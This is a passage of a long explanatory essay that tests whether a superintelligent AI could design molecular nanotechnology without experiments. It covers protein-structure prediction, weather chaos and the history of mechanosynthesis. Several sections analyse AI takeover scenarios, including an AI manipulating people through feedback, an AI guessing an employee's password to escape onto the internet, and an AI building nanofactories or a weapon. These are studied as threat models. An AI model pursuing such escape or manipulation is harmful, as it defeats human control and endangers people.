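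Some natural proteins switch between two very different folds. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues used several versions of AlphaFold to make more than 280,000 predictions for such proteins. They found both folds for 35% of the proteins whose structures had probably been in the training data. For proteins outside the training data, they succeeded in only one of seven cases, despite making about as many additional predictions. The 2024 CASP contest had similar results. Assessors counted five of ten targets with several distinct shapes as partial successes, and only one of those five included an accurate prediction of a previously unseen shape.

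AlphaFold 2 is also weak on mutations. A single changed amino acid can stop a protein from folding, but AlphaFold 2 often predicts nearly the same shape as before. Marina Pak and colleagues (2023) compared how much mutations changed its confidence scores with how much they changed the proteins' measured stability, and found little or no correlation. DeepMind's AlphaMissense, which adapts AlphaFold to estimate whether a mutation causes disease, does much better at that narrower task. It learned partly from which mutations are common in humans and other primates, so it also relies on evidence of which variants have survived.

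Co-folding programs, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of a protein together with a small molecule attached to it. In the 2024 contest, AlphaFold 3's median error for the small molecule's atoms was just over 1 ångström. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider that roughly the accuracy chemists need, so about half of its predictions were good enough. However, most of the proteins were well-known drug targets, and the predictions would have been harder without similar structures that had already been measured.

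Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were much worse. The best ranking had a correlation of 0.42 with the measured one, which means it put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The teams' rankings didn't improve when the organisers gave them the measured structures, so errors in the shapes were not the main problem. Boltz-2, a program released in 2025 and trained on a large collection of binding measurements, came close to the accuracy of slow physics-based calculations on some standard tests of binding strength.

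In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether co-folding programs had learned the physics of binding. They took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced the amino acids in the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed most of the forces that hold ATP in place, but four programs still put ATP in the site. The researchers then filled the site with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should leave no room for ATP. The programs still tended to place ATP in or near the original site, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

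This is strong evidence that the programs partly recall where ATP usually goes. But their errors are easy to detect, since a simple calculation can show that a prediction puts two atoms in the same space. Combining these programs with physics-based ones can also help. The team that did best on antibody complexes in 2024 used a physics-based program to generate starting positions and AlphaFold to refine them.

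### Designing new proteins

In *Tinker*, a short story by the AI researcher Richard Ngo published by Asimov Press, an AI decides that structure predictors won't work well enough for new proteins because they rely on data about similar proteins. It simulates its designs atom by atom instead. Real designers have had more success with the predictors. BindCraft, a program for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, starts with a random sequence and keeps changing it until the structure predictor AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence that the protein will bind. Other programs then improve the sequence and discard doubtful designs.

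The share of designs that work has risen quickly. In 2022, Longxing Cao and colleagues at the University of Washington had to test tens of thousands of designs for each target. A year later, RFdiffusion, from the same laboratory, needed far fewer. BindCraft, Chai-2 (from the company Chai Discovery), and BoltzGen (an open program led by researchers at MIT) followed in 2025.

| Method | Designs tested in the laboratory | Result |
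|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 15,000 to 100,000 per target | Usually far fewer than 1% bound |
| RFdiffusion | 95 for each of five targets | 19% bound |
| BindCraft | At most a few dozen for each of 12 targets | 10% to 100% bound, depending on the target; 46% on average |
| Chai-2 (antibodies) | Up to 20 for each of 52 targets | 16% bound, with at least one success for half of the targets |
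| BoltzGen | Up to 15 of each type for nine unfamiliar targets | At least one strong binder for six targets |

The rates can't be compared directly because the targets and binding tests differed. Chai-2 also designed smaller, simpler proteins, and 68% of those bound. According to Zheng, AI companies were reporting by December 2026 that general-purpose agents could design proteins too.

These results suggest that prediction also works for proteins that evolution has not produced. They support Yudkowsky's point that a designer can choose proteins whose folding is easy to predict. They are also the best evidence so far that computation can replace most of the trials in a real design problem, since a task that took tens of thousands of tests in 2022 now takes 20.

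They are weaker evidence for one-shot design. Suppose a machine needs ten new proteins, each of which must bind to one partner, and every design has a 46% chance of working. If the designer makes one version of each, the chance that all ten work is about 1 in 2,400. If she makes ten versions of each and tests them separately in a single round of experiments, the chance of a full set is 98%.

That calculation assumes that designs fail independently, and Chai-2's results suggest that they don't. If each antibody had an independent 16% chance of success, 20 designs would have produced at least one success for about 97% of the targets, but the actual figure was 50%. Some targets are evidently much harder than others, and making more designs with the same program helps less with those.

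Binding is also one of the easier things to design a protein to do. An enzyme has to hold its target in exactly the right position, help to break or make a bond, and then let go. In 2025, Anna Lauko, Samuel Pellock and colleagues designed enzymes that split ester bonds. The best were far more active than earlier designs, but the team needed several rounds of design and testing to make them. The molecular machine has to make a bond at a chosen spot, so it is more like an enzyme than a binder.

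### Models of whole cells

A designer who wants her protein to work inside a cell has to predict how thousands of other molecules will respond to it. In 2012, Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first computer model of an entire cell, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. Humans have about 20,000 that code for proteins. The model combines 28 smaller models of processes such as copying DNA and making proteins, and simulates the cell as it grows and divides. It does not simulate individual atoms. To build the model, the team used more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications.

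The model correctly predicted whether the cell could survive without a given gene 79% of the time. Guessing that every gene was essential would also have been right 79% of the time, since earlier experiments had found that 382 of the bacterium's 482 protein-coding genes were essential. Unlike that guess, the model could identify some of the genes the cell can do without. Its disagreements with experiments also helped the team find measurements that were probably wrong.

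Newer "virtual cell" models use neural networks trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells. A typical task is to predict how the activity of every gene changes when a researcher switches one or two genes on or off. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven such networks with simple methods. One of these methods multiplies the separate effects of two genes, so if switching on gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and switching on gene B triples it, the method predicts that switching on both will increase it sixfold. None of the networks predicted the effects of pairs more accurately than this method. For single genes missing from the training data, none consistently outperformed a simple linear formula or the average of the effects already measured.

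Other researchers dispute how much this shows. Most genes barely respond to a typical change, so a program can score well on some common measures of accuracy by predicting the average every time. Henry Miller and colleagues argued later in 2025 that several networks beat the simplest methods on measures that avoid this problem. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that its model, State, also beat simple methods. It had trained State on data from almost 170 million undisturbed cells and over 100 million cells that researchers had altered or treated with drugs.

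Even if State's advantage holds up, achieving it took an enormous number of experiments, and the model predicts only gene activity. A prediction only slightly more accurate than the average change is of little use to a designer who wants to know what one new protein will do, and for now she would learn more by putting the protein into a cell.

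## Chaos and missing information

Better programs may correct many of the errors in today's models of proteins and cells. But chaos and missing information would limit even a perfect program on a computer with unlimited power.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

Suppose a prediction about a chaotic system starts with a small error *δ*, which grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. After time *t*, the error is *δ*e^(*λt*), where *λ* is the growth rate. The prediction stops being useful when the error reaches *Δ*, the largest error the user can tolerate. Setting *δ*e^(*λt*) equal to *Δ* and solving for *t* gives the prediction time:

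*t* ≈ (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides *δ* by 1,000, which adds ln(1,000)/*λ*, or about 6.9/*λ*, to the prediction time. If errors double every day, that is about ten extra days, and a further thousandfold improvement adds only another ten.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, that chaos puts a ceiling on some abilities. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited computing power, bound only by the laws of physics. It would still have imprecise instruments and face outside disturbances, heat and quantum effects. Chaos would magnify these small uncertainties until they ruined its predictions.

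In a simplified game of pinball, a ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius, with 5-centimetre gaps between them. If two balls hit a disk at slightly different places, they bounce off in slightly different directions, and by the next disk they are at least five times as far apart. An uncertainty the size of an atom therefore grows about 244 million times in 12 bounces, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could tell whether the ball would hit the next disk or miss it.

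The formula gives the number of bounces before the uncertainty reaches 2 centimetres:

| Uncertainty at the start | Bounces |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

For an 80-gram pinball moving at a metre per second, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle requires a starting error of only about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, far smaller than the atomic-scale uncertainty that Heninger and Johnson say it guarantees. The vibration of atoms in the ball and the disks is a more practical obstacle to precision. But even with the smallest error the principle allows, a simulation could predict only about 22 bounces.

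Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of simpler chaotic systems are often still predictable. The designer of a molecular machine, for example, may only need to know the average force water molecules exert on it. In more complicated systems, the averages can change unpredictably or depend on tiny differences in the starting conditions.

### Steering instead of predicting

Readers objected to the pinball example, which was meant to show that nobody can plan well in a system they can't predict. They replied that good pinball players do plan well. These players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that bring it back, so it spends little time in the chaotic part of the table. One commenter says professionals can keep playing for days, until they are too tired. Another argues that a capable AI would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

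A planner that can't avoid chaos may be able to use feedback, measuring what happens and correcting it. In experimental fusion reactors, for example, fast control systems adjust the magnetic fields that confine an unstable, extremely hot gas. In the pinball example, suppose a camera could locate the ball to within 0.1 millimetres and a device could nudge it after every bounce. The error would reach only 0.5 millimetres before the next correction. If corrections came every four bounces, the error would reach 6 centimetres and the ball would be lost. The controller therefore doesn't need long predictions, but it has to measure, decide and act within the prediction time.

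An AI has feedback when it runs a laboratory robot, adjusts a chemical reactor or talks to someone. This weakens Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that the chaotic activity in even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original's within about a second. But a con artist doesn't need to simulate his victim's brain, because he can watch how the victim reacts and change his story.

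Feedback doesn't help an AI that can't see what is happening or can't respond in time. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with someone building nanofactories. The AI would have to predict every step in advance, which AI Impacts rightly calls ridiculous.

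The AI in Yudkowsky's nanofactory plan would also lack feedback at some steps. Once someone has mixed the proteins in a beaker, the AI can't adjust the mixture unless that person reports back or an instrument sends it data. The designer could build feedback into the machine, much as living cells regulate their own chemistry, but the control mechanism would have to work on the first attempt, and the designer would have to foresee the disturbances it must correct.

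### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-studied example of chaos. Forecasters commonly call a forecast skilful if its predicted departures from normal weather correlate at 0.6 or higher with the actual ones. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) puts the limit of skilful forecasts at around ten days, up from seven days 30 years earlier. It estimates that making the errors in a forecast's starting conditions ten times smaller would extend that limit by up to five days.

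The traditional limit on weather forecasting is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 study in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows only about sevenfold in two weeks, and measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by about 50 days.

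The formula probably overestimates how far ahead weather can be forecast, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Palmer (2024) explains this with an idealised example in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Suppose a computer model can forecast storms seven days ahead, and its only errors come from features too small for its grid. Halving the grid spacing adds smaller features, whose errors double twice as fast, so the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. However fine the grid becomes, the total never exceeds 14 days. Palmer notes that nobody knows whether such a limit follows rigorously from the equations of fluid motion.

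AI weather models offer a new way to test the limit. They learn from about 40 years of past weather, although an earlier estimate put the amount needed to forecast from past data at 10³⁰ years. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the estimate assumed the much cruder method of finding a past day that closely resembles today. Like Levinthal's count of protein shapes, the estimate was a poor guide to what a better method could do.

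The best AI weather models now outperform physics-based ones on many measures and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026). But this speed has not made forecasts useful much further ahead. In tests by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, forecasts from Pangu-Weather, one of the leading AI models, remained skilful for 9.3 days.

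Vonich and Hakim argue that the atmosphere is more predictable than this. They took GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until the results matched the weather that had occurred. The changes were about the size of typical errors in estimates of those conditions, but they reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86%. In 61 cases, the researchers matched the forecasts to 32 days of weather, and these forecasts stayed skilful for 27.5 days on average. Vonich and Hakim suggest that errors in small features may affect large weather patterns less than most researchers think.

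But these adjustments to the starting conditions were fitted to known weather, and nobody has a way to find the right ones in advance. When the fit covered only the first 14 days, errors afterwards grew much as they do in a new forecast. The adjustments also seem to have partly corrected for errors in GraphCast itself, since they reduced its error at four days by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%.

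AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), reduced the starting errors to a thousandth of their usual size in six AI models and one physics-based model. In the physics-based model, these errors grew very quickly around storms and then spread to larger weather patterns. None of the AI models reproduced this realistically. In some, the errors did not grow rapidly at first, while in others the rapid early growth came from numerical noise, which could depend on the type of processor. Chen and colleagues found that four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts also reproduced this early growth poorly.

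Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the reason is that the training data leave out small, fast changes. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps from one to 24 hours. Small errors grew much faster in the one-hour version, closer to how they grow in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were skilful for only two days. The 24-hour version seems to learn the average effect of small features without learning how quickly errors in them grow.

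A model can do better by leaving out details, which helps a designer who only needs to predict large-scale behaviour. For the same reason, a long run of accurate weather in GraphCast doesn't prove that the real atmosphere is equally predictable. The two-week limit may be too strict, but these studies don't provide a way to exceed it with a detailed forecast made in advance. A planner who needed particular winds a month from now would have to wait for them or change the plan to work in any wind.

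### A password and a cat

Often the missing fact is much simpler than the exact state of the atmosphere. In an example from titotal, an AI chats for a week with an employee who has set a password of up to ten characters to keep it off the internet. titotal asks whether the AI could guess the password on its first try, using only the chat and a month of computing.

There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible passwords of ten letters and digits if capitals count separately, so the AI needs about 60 bits of information to identify one. It can do better than a random guess, for example by favouring English words if the employee is a native speaker. Subtler clues are much harder to use. An irritable reply might be due to the employee's personality, an argument with the boss or a car alarm in the night.

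titotal then supposes that the AI finds a note saying the password is the name of the employee's first cat. The employee's parents had adopted the cat from someone else, so the name depended on the habits of a stranger they met 20 years ago. Almost nothing in the chat would help the AI work it out.

Critics reply that people often choose passwords that are easy to guess. The note about the cat helps the AI a lot, because some cat names are common. If the most common name belonged to one cat in 100 (an invented figure), the AI would have a 1% chance of guessing right. A reader of titotal's essay reports trying to guess about ten passwords and getting two right on the first try. The reader admits this record is biased, since they only tried when they thought they had a chance, and people who never succeed tend not to mention it.

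An AI could be selective too. If it could make one guess for each of 500 people, each with an independent 1% chance of being right, it would have a 99% chance of at least one success. It might also look for a flaw in the software instead of guessing the password, which titotal agrees would be smarter. But if a computer had chosen the password's ten characters at random, no amount of thought about the employee would improve the AI's first guess.

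### A block of silicon

titotal's other example is a block of silicon whose band gap someone wants to know. Even an exact solution of the Schrödinger equation would not be enough, because the answer depends on what is in the block. Crystalline silicon has a band gap of about 1.1 electronvolts, while in amorphous silicon, whose atoms are less orderly, it is about 1.7. Impurities matter even more for some other properties. One phosphorus atom for every 50 million silicon atoms can make pure silicon conduct electricity tens of thousands of times better.

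Someone with the block could find out fairly easily by passing a current through it to measure how well it conducts, or by cutting a thin slice and seeing which colours of light it absorbs. This requires access to the block and standard equipment, but no new theory or long series of failed prototypes. Alternatively, the AI could ask for silicon of a known purity.

The same is true of many facts about the molecular machine's surroundings. A laboratory can test a water sample for metal ions with ordinary instruments, and such a routine request is unlikely to make anyone suspicious. A plan that needs only a few such measurements could be nearly as fast as one-shot design.

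Other missing facts would take far more work to collect. To build the weapon in Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI might have to learn how human bodies differ, which would require data on a great many people.

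## The record of molecular nanotechnology

Nobody has built molecular nanotechnology, the invention that Yudkowsky and his critics argue about most. The best-known proposal is in *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book that Eric Drexler based on his doctoral thesis. It describes factories in which tiny machines make products by pressing reactive molecules together at chosen spots, a process Drexler calls mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift around in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide in the right way.

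*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the main claims of Drexler's book. One device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a factory would assemble a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if each operation added one atom, the factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Drexler also expects factories to build more factories, doubling their capacity in under 10,000 seconds. If a single device could copy itself that quickly, it would take about 52 doublings, or six days, to make enough devices, so most of the difficulty lies in building the first device.

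### Stiff parts and simple calculations

Drexler chose parts that he could analyse without exact simulation. He favours "diamondoid" materials, in which strong bonds hold the atoms in a rigid three-dimensional network, as in diamond. His *Design of Diamondoid Nanomachines* gives the reasons: such parts are stable, their behaviour is easier to predict, and heat shakes them less.

The shaking matters because a tool has to reach one atom without touching its neighbours. A part with stiffness *s* typically wobbles by √(*kT*/*s*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by 0.02 nanometres. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, estimates that a diamondoid rod 10 nanometres long wobbles by about 0.01 nanometres if it is 1 nanometre wide, but by 0.1 nanometres if it is 0.3 nanometres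 wide. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the thicker rod would reliably hit its target but the thinner one would often miss.

A crude calculation is enough here because the margin for error is large. With a typical wobble of 0.02 nanometres, a tool strays by 0.15 nanometres in a given direction about once in 16 trillion tries. If the designer has overestimated the stiffness by a factor of two, it happens about once in nine million tries, which is still rare enough for a machine of a few thousand atoms.

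But a robot arm needs bulk to be stiff. Drexler's design for one is 100 nanometres long and contains about four million atoms, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. To build the first one, someone would have to place those atoms without already having such an arm.

Stiffness also helps more with some calculations than with others. While a gear turns, its bonds stay the same, so a program can treat the atoms as balls on springs. Johnson (2006), in *Institutions for Simulations*, writes that such programs could handle hundreds of thousands of atoms but could not model in detail how chemical bonds change. Programs that calculated these changes from quantum mechanics could handle only very small systems. The least certain part of Drexler's proposal was therefore the chemistry at the tip of the tool, where bonds form and break.

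### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in the 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* that Drexler's tiny robots would never arrive. Freitas and Merkle quote the article's two main objections. The first, "fat fingers", is that between 5 and 15 atoms move during an ordinary reaction, and there isn't room for enough manipulators to control them all. The second, "sticky fingers", is that atoms would stick to the manipulator, so it often couldn't release them in the right place.

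Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded without being held. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also guide reactions without fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains this letter and three others.

Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said it would need water. He argued that it could then make the materials of living things, but not steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler had in mind an enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley wanted to know what it was.

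Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them, for example by reacting gases with surfaces. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together and keep them away from anything else they might react with. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or make something else.

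In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, because the atoms have to move along a particular path and a robot arm controls only a few of their motions. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Smalley did not show that mechanosynthesis is impossible. His claim about water was wrong as a general rule, since chemists carry out many precise reactions in other liquids. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a 2004 letter in which Drexler said he knew of no scientist willing to endorse the claim. Freitas and Merkle add that ribosomes build proteins by positioning molecules, so neither kind of finger problem can be fundamental. But ribosomes repeat the same kind of bond, so they can't show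 how long Smalley's list is, and in 2003 Drexler had few experiments that could show it.

### The National Research Council's verdict

The US Congress asked the National Research Council to assess whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing, and the council's committee decided to consider Drexler's ideas too. The resulting report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), accepts that his arguments use established science. But it concludes that the range of possible reactions and their error rates, speed and energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

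The committee mainly objected that a calculation can show a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. Drexler's structures might be easy to build, but only with tools that did not exist. The committee compared his work to Tsiolkovsky's early rocket calculations and recommended funding researchers who could do experiments to test and guide the theory. According to Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee wanted experiments to provide "ground truth for abstract models".

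### A computed toolset for diamond

Freitas and Merkle had already begun to calculate which tools might build diamond. One of their designs uses two germanium atoms to attach a pair of carbon atoms to a small cage. The tool presses the pair onto a diamond surface, the carbon atoms bond to the surface, and the tool pulls away. In a 2023 essay on diamondoid nanotechnology, titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall and then ripping your hand away.

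According to the calculations, the carbon pair would bond easily to the diamond surface, releasing about 3 electronvolts of energy. Pulling the tool away and leaving the pair behind would take about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply. But pulling the tool away with the pair still attached would take less. In the simulations, the tool failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and a version with silicon instead of germanium failed every time.

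A later simulation of a 200-atom diamond surface, which used more than 100,000 hours of processor time, gave a different answer. According to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the germanium tool placed the pair successfully at both room temperature and 80 kelvin (−193 °C). titotal finds it strange that the atoms would reliably end up in the higher-energy arrangement. Without an experiment, it is hard to know which simulation to trust.

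In 2008, Freitas and Merkle proposed a set of nine tools that could in theory build diamond, graphene and more copies of the tools. They used density functional theory to analyse 1,620 structures, and described 65 reaction sequences with 328 steps. They also found 354 ways the reactions could go wrong. They expected the tools to be highly reliable at 80 kelvin and moderately reliable at room temperature.

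Cooling helps if the calculation has identified the right reaction. Suppose the intended reaction has an energy barrier 0.5 electronvolts lower than that of the only competing reaction. At room temperature, the competing reaction occurs instead about once in 250 million tries, and at 80 kelvin almost never. The 0.5 electronvolt margin is more than twice the average error of B3LYP, the functional Freitas and Merkle used, so the calculation would usually identify the right reaction.

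But if the two barriers are close and the calculation ranks them in the wrong order, cooling makes the intended reaction rarer. If its barrier is actually 0.1 electronvolts higher than its competitor's, the intended reaction happens about 2% of the time at room temperature and about once in two million tries at 80 kelvin.

### Ten months with diamond

Before *Nanosystems* appeared, experimenters could already move single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which brings a sharp tip so close to a surface that a small current flows between them. In 1990, Don Eigler's team at IBM reported spelling out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel. The atoms were only weakly attached to the nickel and slid across it. In 2003, a Japanese team used mechanical force alone to remove single silicon atoms from a silicon surface and put atoms back, at 78 kelvin. Rintamaki considers this one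 of the most important experiments in the field because it showed that mechanosynthesis was possible.

Almost nobody tried the same with diamond. Freitas and Merkle's collaboration included just one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had earlier criticised Drexler's ideas. In 2008, his team began trying to image a diamond surface clearly enough to see whether a tool had placed any atoms. After ten months, it had only a few blurry images.

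Moriarty told titotal that the problems came from working with diamond rather than silicon. When a microscope's tip gets damaged on silicon, an experimenter can usually repair it by pressing it gently into the surface or applying a pulse of voltage. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. Preparing a good diamond surface was also much harder than preparing silicon, which needs little more than heating to about 1,200 °C and cooling.

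The team switched to silicon and used mechanical force to flip pairs of atoms on its surface back and forth. This made a tiny switch but did not add any atoms. According to Rintamaki, as of 2024 nobody had published an experiment directly following up the 2008 toolset. titotal called the research "fairly dead" and guessed that diamondoid nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all.

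### Carbon pairs on silicon

Less than three years later, CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, had placed carbon atoms mechanically. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) introduced the company's method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. The method reverses the microscope's usual arrangement. The probe is a flat silicon chip, and molecules standing on the surface below serve as both the sharp tips and the tools.

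This avoids much of Moriarty's trouble with tips. An ordinary metal tip ends in an unknown arrangement of atoms, whereas chemists can make many copies of one tool molecule. If a tool binds badly to the surface or has already been used, the experimenter moves to another.

The company's main tool is a small cage with three legs, topped by a germanium atom and a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap. A voltage removes the cap and makes the carbon pair reactive. The experimenter turns the voltage off and brings the silicon chip closer until the pair bonds to it. When the experimenter pulls the chip away, the pair may stay on the chip, stay on the tool, or pull a silicon atom out of the chip.

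Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, calculated that breaking the germanium-carbon bond takes 5.213 electronvolts and breaking the silicon-carbon bond takes 5.184. The difference, 0.029 electronvolts, is smaller than the usual standard of chemical accuracy, 0.043, so the calculation could not reliably predict which bond would break. In the laboratory, the pair stayed on the chip in 107 of 197 attempts.

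They then designed a tool for removing silicon, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium. The carbon raised the strength of the tool's own bond to 5.488 electronvolts. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. This is good evidence for Drexler's approach. A margin of 0.3 electronvolts was enough to guide a successful design, though a margin of 0.03 had been useless for prediction.

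Adding carbon became more reliable when the company prepared the surface first. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, covered the silicon with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon pair to go. They then built on the pairs they had placed:

| Step | Successes | Rate |
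|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair too | 27 of 32 | 84% |

They also placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. Their simulations matched the images and showed how the chains could form. But the experimenters found how far to move the chip by trial rather than by simulation. They brought it closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres and took an image after each step until they saw a change.

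These experiments partly support both Smalley and Drexler. Smalley's claim that pushing molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction was nearly right on bare silicon, where only 54% of attempts placed the carbon pair. Drexler was right that better conditions could fix this. However, the company has so far published only a few reactions, and none of them builds diamond.

The success rates are also too low for building a large structure. If every step worked 93% of the time and any error were fatal, the chance of completing 1,000 steps in a row would be about one in 3 × 10³¹. At 99.99% per step, it would be 90%. Correcting errors would help, and Blue and colleagues have already used their tool to remove stray silicon atoms. But each tool molecule places only one carbon pair, and the experimenter has to line up a new molecule for the next pair, so the process is far slower than a million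 operations a second.

### Proteins and DNA

Cells are full of molecular machines made of proteins, so we know such machines are possible. Some assemble themselves. The National Research Council gives the example of the bacterial ribosome, whose roughly 55 proteins and several RNA molecules come together in a test tube under the right conditions. Researchers can also modify natural machines. One team altered a rotating protein motor so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc started it again.

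DNA is even easier to design with. In 2006, Paul Rothemund introduced DNA origami, in which about 200 short strands fold one long strand into a chosen shape. Each short strand binds to particular stretches of the long one and pulls them together. A designer can use the rules of base pairing to work out which short strands to order, without solving the Schrödinger equation. Researchers have since made spheres, cubes and flasks, and one team tested a DNA device against tumours in mice.

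This is strong evidence that people can design some molecular structures with simple calculations, but not that they could design Drexler's machines the same way. DNA and proteins are soft, and most of them work only in water, so Smalley's objection applies more strongly to them. A commenter on titotal's essay points out that without stiff parts, each step succeeds only with some probability, and the system needs other machines for repair and recycling.

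Errors also accumulate as self-assembled structures get larger. The National Research Council warns that beyond some level of complexity, almost no copies would be correct. Chemists can partly compensate by making an enormous number of copies at once and discarding the faulty ones. CBN's experimenters build one structure at a time, so they have to fix any errors or start again.

Drexler's 2003 plan combined the two approaches. Researchers would use self-assembly to make simple machines in liquid, use those machines to partly control where reactions happen, and then build better ones. Yudkowsky's scenario also starts with proteins. titotal doubts that proteins would help much with the next step, since a wobbly protein would hold a tool less steadily than a computer-controlled microscope does. Nobody has yet used protein or DNA machines to build the stiff machinery that Drexler describes.

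### Calculation, equipment and effort

More accurate calculations could have solved some of these problems, such as whether the germanium tool leaves its carbon pair on diamond and how often CBN's first tool would succeed on bare silicon. These questions involve a small number of atoms near the tip, so a superintelligence with better methods could plausibly answer them without an experiment.

No calculation could have repaired Moriarty's microscope tip or cleaned his diamond. A cleverer designer might have avoided these problems by thinking of something like CBN's inverted microscope, since scanning tunnelling microscopes and clean silicon surfaces were both available in the 1980s. But someone still had to synthesise the tool molecules, make the chips, and learn what each tool looked like before and after a reaction, work for which the paper by Blue and colleagues lists 58 authors.

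Progress has been slow largely because people have put little effort into it. Rintamaki found only a handful of relevant experiments from the three decades after *Nanosystems*. He writes that the US government funded Smalley's kind of nanotechnology almost exclusively, and that nobody funded the research plan Drexler proposed in 2007. Ten months of work by one team is little evidence of what a large, well-funded programme could have done with diamond.

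Even so, supporters of nanotechnology have repeatedly been too optimistic. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle suggested that the first molecular assembler might appear between 2015 and 2019, and said the schedule depended more on money than on technical difficulty. Lack of money may explain why their forecast was wrong, but CBN's results show that there were also practical problems to solve.

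### Building tools to build tools

One commenter on titotal's essay runs a molecular nanotechnology company and argues that no amount of intelligence could make developing the technology a one-shot process. Simulations that take days or weeks often disagree with laboratory results. AI could help a great deal with designing gears and bearings, whose bonds don't change, but finding reactions that build them would take years of experiments. Researchers would first have to synthesise new molecules and study the surfaces they planned to use.

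The commenter's best argument is that mechanosynthesis has no equivalent of the archive of protein structures used to train AlphaFold 2. If an AI invented a faster way to predict mechanosynthetic reactions, it would have few published results to check its predictions against, and some of those are probably wrong.

Another commenter replied that human failures show little about what a much better designer could do. He or she suggested that a superintelligence might notice patterns in existing data that people have missed, invent better algorithms, or find a restricted set of reactions that are easy to predict. A third commenter imagined 10,000 of the smartest engineers thinking for a billion years, with plenty of computing power but no useful experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40% chance of success. The company's head answered that even they couldn't work out something they had no evidence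 about, such as how many fingers he was holding behind his back.

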